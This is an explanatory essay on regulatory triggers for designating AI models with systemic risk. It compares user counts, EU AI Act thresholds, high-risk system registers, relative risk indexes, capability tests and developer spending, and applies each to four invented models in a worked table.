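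Each company that offers a model to users, whether it developed the model or only hosts it, would have to send the authority a monthly file, and the authority would add up the figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues propose two thresholds. A host would have to report once it had thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. The authority could later adjust this threshold to cover, say, 90 percent of all use. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only at a much higher level, probably millions of users.

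They give no exact figures because nobody knows how many people use each model. Companies would therefore report for several months before the authority set the thresholds.

Röttger and colleagues also considered and rejected easier sources. Download counts and search statistics show a model's popularity, but not how many people in the EU use it each month, and they are easy to inflate. Surveys don't work either, because people who use ChatGPT rarely know which version of which model answered them.

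But counting each version separately creates a loophole. A company with 12 million users could spread them evenly over four versions and keep each one below a threshold of 5 million. To prevent this, a regulator would have to define which versions are closely related and count their users together.

### User thresholds in European law

The EU already regulates online platforms by reach. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, has extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

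Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Act lists the number of registered end-users as a separate criterion but gives no figure for it.

These thresholds are hard to compare because business users vary so much in size. Ten thousand of them could be self-employed translators, for a total of 10,000 people, or companies with 4,500 users each, for a total of 45 million. A phone maker that put the model on 45 million phones could count as a single business user.

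Having more than 10,000 business users is one criterion the Commission considers when it designates individual models as posing systemic risk, but it does not automatically put a model in that category. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether reach is enough without frontier capabilities. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page suggests that it is, since a model can qualify through its capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats such capabilities as essential. On that reading, a popular 8-billion-parameter model would fall outside the category.

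Röttger and colleagues consider a reach criterion legally feasible. Article 51 supports this view because it lets the Commission designate a model for its "impact" as well as its capabilities, but the definition counts against it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Even if the Commission could designate a popular small model, some of the resulting duties would not fit. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main risks in a late draft of the Code of Practice all concerned frontier capabilities. The required risk reports could usefully include tests for bias. But the duty to protect the model's parameters against theft would not reduce bias, and it would be pointless if the developer had already published them.

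### Late counts and open-weight models

The main difficulty is that nobody knows a model's reach until after its release. If a model takes three months to gain 5 million users and its provider then has six months to comply, people will have used it for nine months before the extra duties begin. This delay may be tolerable for bias or false answers, because the developer can retrain the model or change its instructions. It is worse for privacy breaches, because nobody can make a leaked phone number private again.

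Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have no central user count. Röttger and colleagues propose that every sufficiently large host, including a company that runs a copy only for its employees, report how many users it has. They leave out people who run a model on their own computers, because they don't expect such use to add up to millions.

That assumption may fail for small models. A phone can run one without sending any requests to a host, so there would be no record of use to report. A regulator could at least ask the phone maker how many phones it had sold with the model installed.

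Regulators also have to decide who should carry out the extra duties. Hosts might report that 8 million people use an open-weight model, but its developer can't change the copies they use. The developer could publish a corrected version, but each host would decide whether to install it. It might make more sense to give some of the duties, such as testing for bias, to the largest hosts.

Voluntary disclosure would not provide the missing figures. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al.) scored ten major developers and found that none disclosed significant information about the effects of its main model, such as the number of users.

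### Counting the products that use a model

Bommasani (2023), in *Drawing Lines*, also prefers to regulate by demonstrated impact. His example is the Digital Services Act, but he points out that most people use a foundation model through a product, so its users are harder to count than a social network's. He proposes making companies name the foundation model they use when they register a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool. Anyone could then count the systems that depend on each model, much as Google Scholar counts citations. This would also work for open-weight models.

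In a proposal for the final AI Act negotiations, Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre where Bommasani worked, listed seven possible measures of impact:

| Measure | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| Paying customers | The model's developer |
| High-risk systems that use the model | The public register |
| Users of those high-risk systems | The public register |
| High-risk areas covered, such as employment | The public register |
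| All applications that use the model | Developers and distributors together, or market surveillance |
| Users of all those applications | Developers and distributors together, or market surveillance |
| Requests sent to the model | Developers and distributors together, or market surveillance |

The choice of measure can change which model ranks as having more impact. Suppose one model powers 200 recipe apps with 20 million users, and another powers 12 recruitment and credit tools with 4,000 users. The recipe model ranks higher by number of applications or users, but the other ranks higher by number of high-risk systems. For bias, the number of high-risk systems is more relevant. Counting the applicants and borrowers whom the tools assess would be better still, and the employers and banks should know that number.

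Counting products also avoids a problem with compute thresholds. Image generators typically need much less compute than language models, so a single threshold either misses influential image models or covers a large number of language models. Bommasani's example of an influential model that a high threshold would miss is Stable Diffusion, which people have used to make pornographic images.

The register would miss general chatbots, because they are not high-risk systems. It would also depend on companies declaring their systems honestly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns of this risk, citing an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it covered them, which led to widespread non-compliance. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so the register would probably contain little before then.

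### A threshold that moves with the market

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a relative one. Every year, regulators would rank models by an index of risk and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income and so rises with it. The index would combine compute with other measures, including tests for specific dangers that worry governments. Regulators could rank biological models separately from general ones, because the two use such different amounts of compute.

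A threshold that covers a fixed share of models, such as the top 10 percent, would not become obsolete as algorithms improve, and it would always cover some current models. Regulators could also predict their workload, at least as long as the number of models stayed about the same. The top 10 percent of 200 models is 20 models. If developers added 800 small ones, the top 10 percent would be 100, and some of the additional 80 could be models that the regulator had considered harmless the year before.

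A ranking shows which models are riskier than others, but not whether any of them is dangerous. If 60 of the 200 models were dangerous, examining 20 would miss at least 40. If only five were, at least 15 of the examinations would find no danger. Developers would also find it hard to plan, since whether a model makes the list depends partly on what their competitors release. They could try to improve a model's position by training it for the tests in the index.

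### Capability tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks to decide when a model needs stronger security and tighter release controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes.

A law would also need a way to identify the most capable models overall. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using principal components analysis to combine scores on existing benchmarks into a single number. This statistical method finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at coding and science, that number can capture most of the differences between them.

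A capability score could identify frontier models better than compute does, but it would reveal little about the four harms. For example, a very capable model may still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining the capability trigger with separate safety benchmarks.

Test results become available only during or after training, and they depend on which test is used. A law that relied on BBQ, for example, would have cleared GPT-4 despite its stereotyped associations.

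*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises the more serious objection that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if discovering one brings extra duties. Regulators could avoid this by requiring independent tests, but they would then need another way to decide which models to test.

A capability test is also no use if the law does not cover the model. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, although other researchers doubt that such tools add much to the danger. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its guidelines largely reserve that term for models that work with human language. It may therefore be unable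 to designate ESM3, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences.

Compute probably would not help either. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which anyone can download. That seems far too high for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The published figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better than the downloadable one. If it belongs to the largest version, the downloadable one was below even the special threshold of 10^23 operations that President Biden's executive order set for biological models.

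### The developer's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic's June 2026 framework uses the same amount in one of its tests.

A company knows its budget before it trains a model, and a regulator can check its accounts. If the extra duties depended on that budget, they would cover all the company's risky activities, including using models only internally, running groups of small models that work together, and poorly protecting valuable training methods. The law would not have to define when an updated model becomes a new one, which is difficult when developers change their models constantly.

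A company could try to escape by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. (They put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten.)

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that accounting rules should not discourage developers from reducing risks. For example, if safety testing counted towards the $1 billion spending threshold, a company that had spent $990 million would have a reason not to spend another $20 million on testing.

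The California experts are sceptical of triggers based on a developer's size. Some influential AI companies have few employees, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending largely solves the second problem, but it doesn't solve the first if a small company like DeepSeek can build a powerful model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models from behind the frontier. Their proposal isn't meant for everyday harms, many of which they would leave to existing law.

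### Combined triggers

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether governments should use compute thresholds at all, and suggests that combining compute with test results might work better than using either alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly suggests that compute, if governments use it at all, may work best as a first filter, which is the use Heim and Koessler defend.

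Which models a law regulates depends on how it combines its criteria as well as which ones it uses. Wachter would lower the European compute threshold and add criteria such as the number of users. If a model had to meet both the compute and user criteria, adding the user criterion would mean fewer models were regulated. If meeting either were enough, more models would be regulated, possibly including a popular model trained with very little compute. The second version better fits her argument about harmful small models.

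The California experts also recommend a system for reporting incidents, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It could draw attention to a small model that nobody had thought to test. But reporting is often incomplete even when it is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. A job applicant also can't report that a model ranked her unfairly if she doesn't know that it ranked her. Incident reports would therefore probably be more useful for invented court cases than for biased shortlists.

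### Four models under each trigger

The following table applies these triggers to four invented models, using invented thresholds where a proposal gives no figure. The developer of the popular small model has published its parameters, so its user numbers have to come from whoever hosts it. The rarely used small model is unusually good at cyberattacks because its developer trained it on the output of a much stronger model.

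| | Small, widely used | Small, rarely used | Large, widely used | Large, unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Monthly users in the EU | 30 million | 2,000 | 60 million | None outside the company |
| Business users in the EU | 12,000 | 5 | 80,000 | None |
| High-risk systems that use it | 60 | None | 150 | None |
| Developer's yearly AI research spending | $300 million | $4 million | $9 billion | $3 billion |
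| Dangerous skill at cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Does the trigger cover it?** | | | | |
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 million monthly users | Yes, if hosts report | No | Yes | No |
| 45 million monthly users | No | No | Yes | No |
| 10,000 business users | Yes, if hosts report | No | Yes | No |
| 50 high-risk systems | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Top 10 percent on a risk index | No | No | Yes | Yes, if its developer must report it |
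| Cyberattack test | No | Yes, if somebody tests it | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion in research spending | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute above 10^25, then a cyberattack test | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute above 10^24 and 5 million users | No | No | Yes | No |
| Compute above 10^24 or 5 million users | Yes, if hosts report | No | Yes | Yes |

Every trigger covers the large, popular model, so a law that seems to work well for ChatGPT may still work badly for other models. Only the cyberattack test identifies the rarely used small model, and that model would never be tested if compute were used as a first filter. If the small model lacked its dangerous skill, none of the triggers would cover it, which seems right for a model with 2,000 users.

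The row for the risk index depends on some further invented numbers. Suppose the index is the average of a model's percentile ranks for compute, skill at cyberattacks and bias, and that the top 10 percent of models score at least 80:

Small, widely used: (40 + 30 + 94) / 3 ≈ 55

Small, rarely used: (40 + 98 + 50) / 3 ≈ 63

Large, widely used: (90 + 95 + 60) / 3 ≈ 82

Large, unreleased: (99 + 99 + 60) / 3 = 86

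The rarely used model is better at cyberattacks than 98 percent of models, but its average is too low for the list. If bias counted for half the index and the other measures for a quarter each, the popular small model would overtake it, with 64.5 against 59.5. Choosing the weights therefore means judging which harm matters more. A regulator who examined the top 10 percent on each measure separately would find both small models, but would have a longer list to examine.

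### Everyday harms and catastrophic capabilities

For false answers and bias, a regulator could roughly estimate each part of the earlier formula for expected harm. A model's reach roughly indicates the number of uses, testing can estimate the errors per use, and the number of high-risk systems that depend on the model gives some idea of how much harm an error does. The regulator could start with the most widely used models, then test them for bias and false answers. Waiting until a model is widely used is a disadvantage, but these harms mostly build up over many uses, so correcting a model after release still prevents many of them.

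Reach, the number of people who use a model, is less useful for regulating misinformation and privacy breaches. It can help find chatbots that repeat falsehoods to millions of people, but a propaganda site may have only a few staff who use a model, and the site's readers don't count as users. Privacy breaches may occur when personal data is collected, before the model has any users. A better trigger for privacy would be the amount of personal data in the training text, together with a test of how much of it the model reproduces.

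If a model has catastrophic capabilities, one malicious user may be enough to cause a disaster, and the model could also do serious damage inside the company that built it. A regulator therefore needs a trigger that works before release, such as planned compute or the developer's budget, followed by tests of the model itself. That would cover the large unreleased model in the table. To find the small model with the dangerous skill, the regulator would also have to test some models below both thresholds, perhaps those trained on the output of much stronger models.
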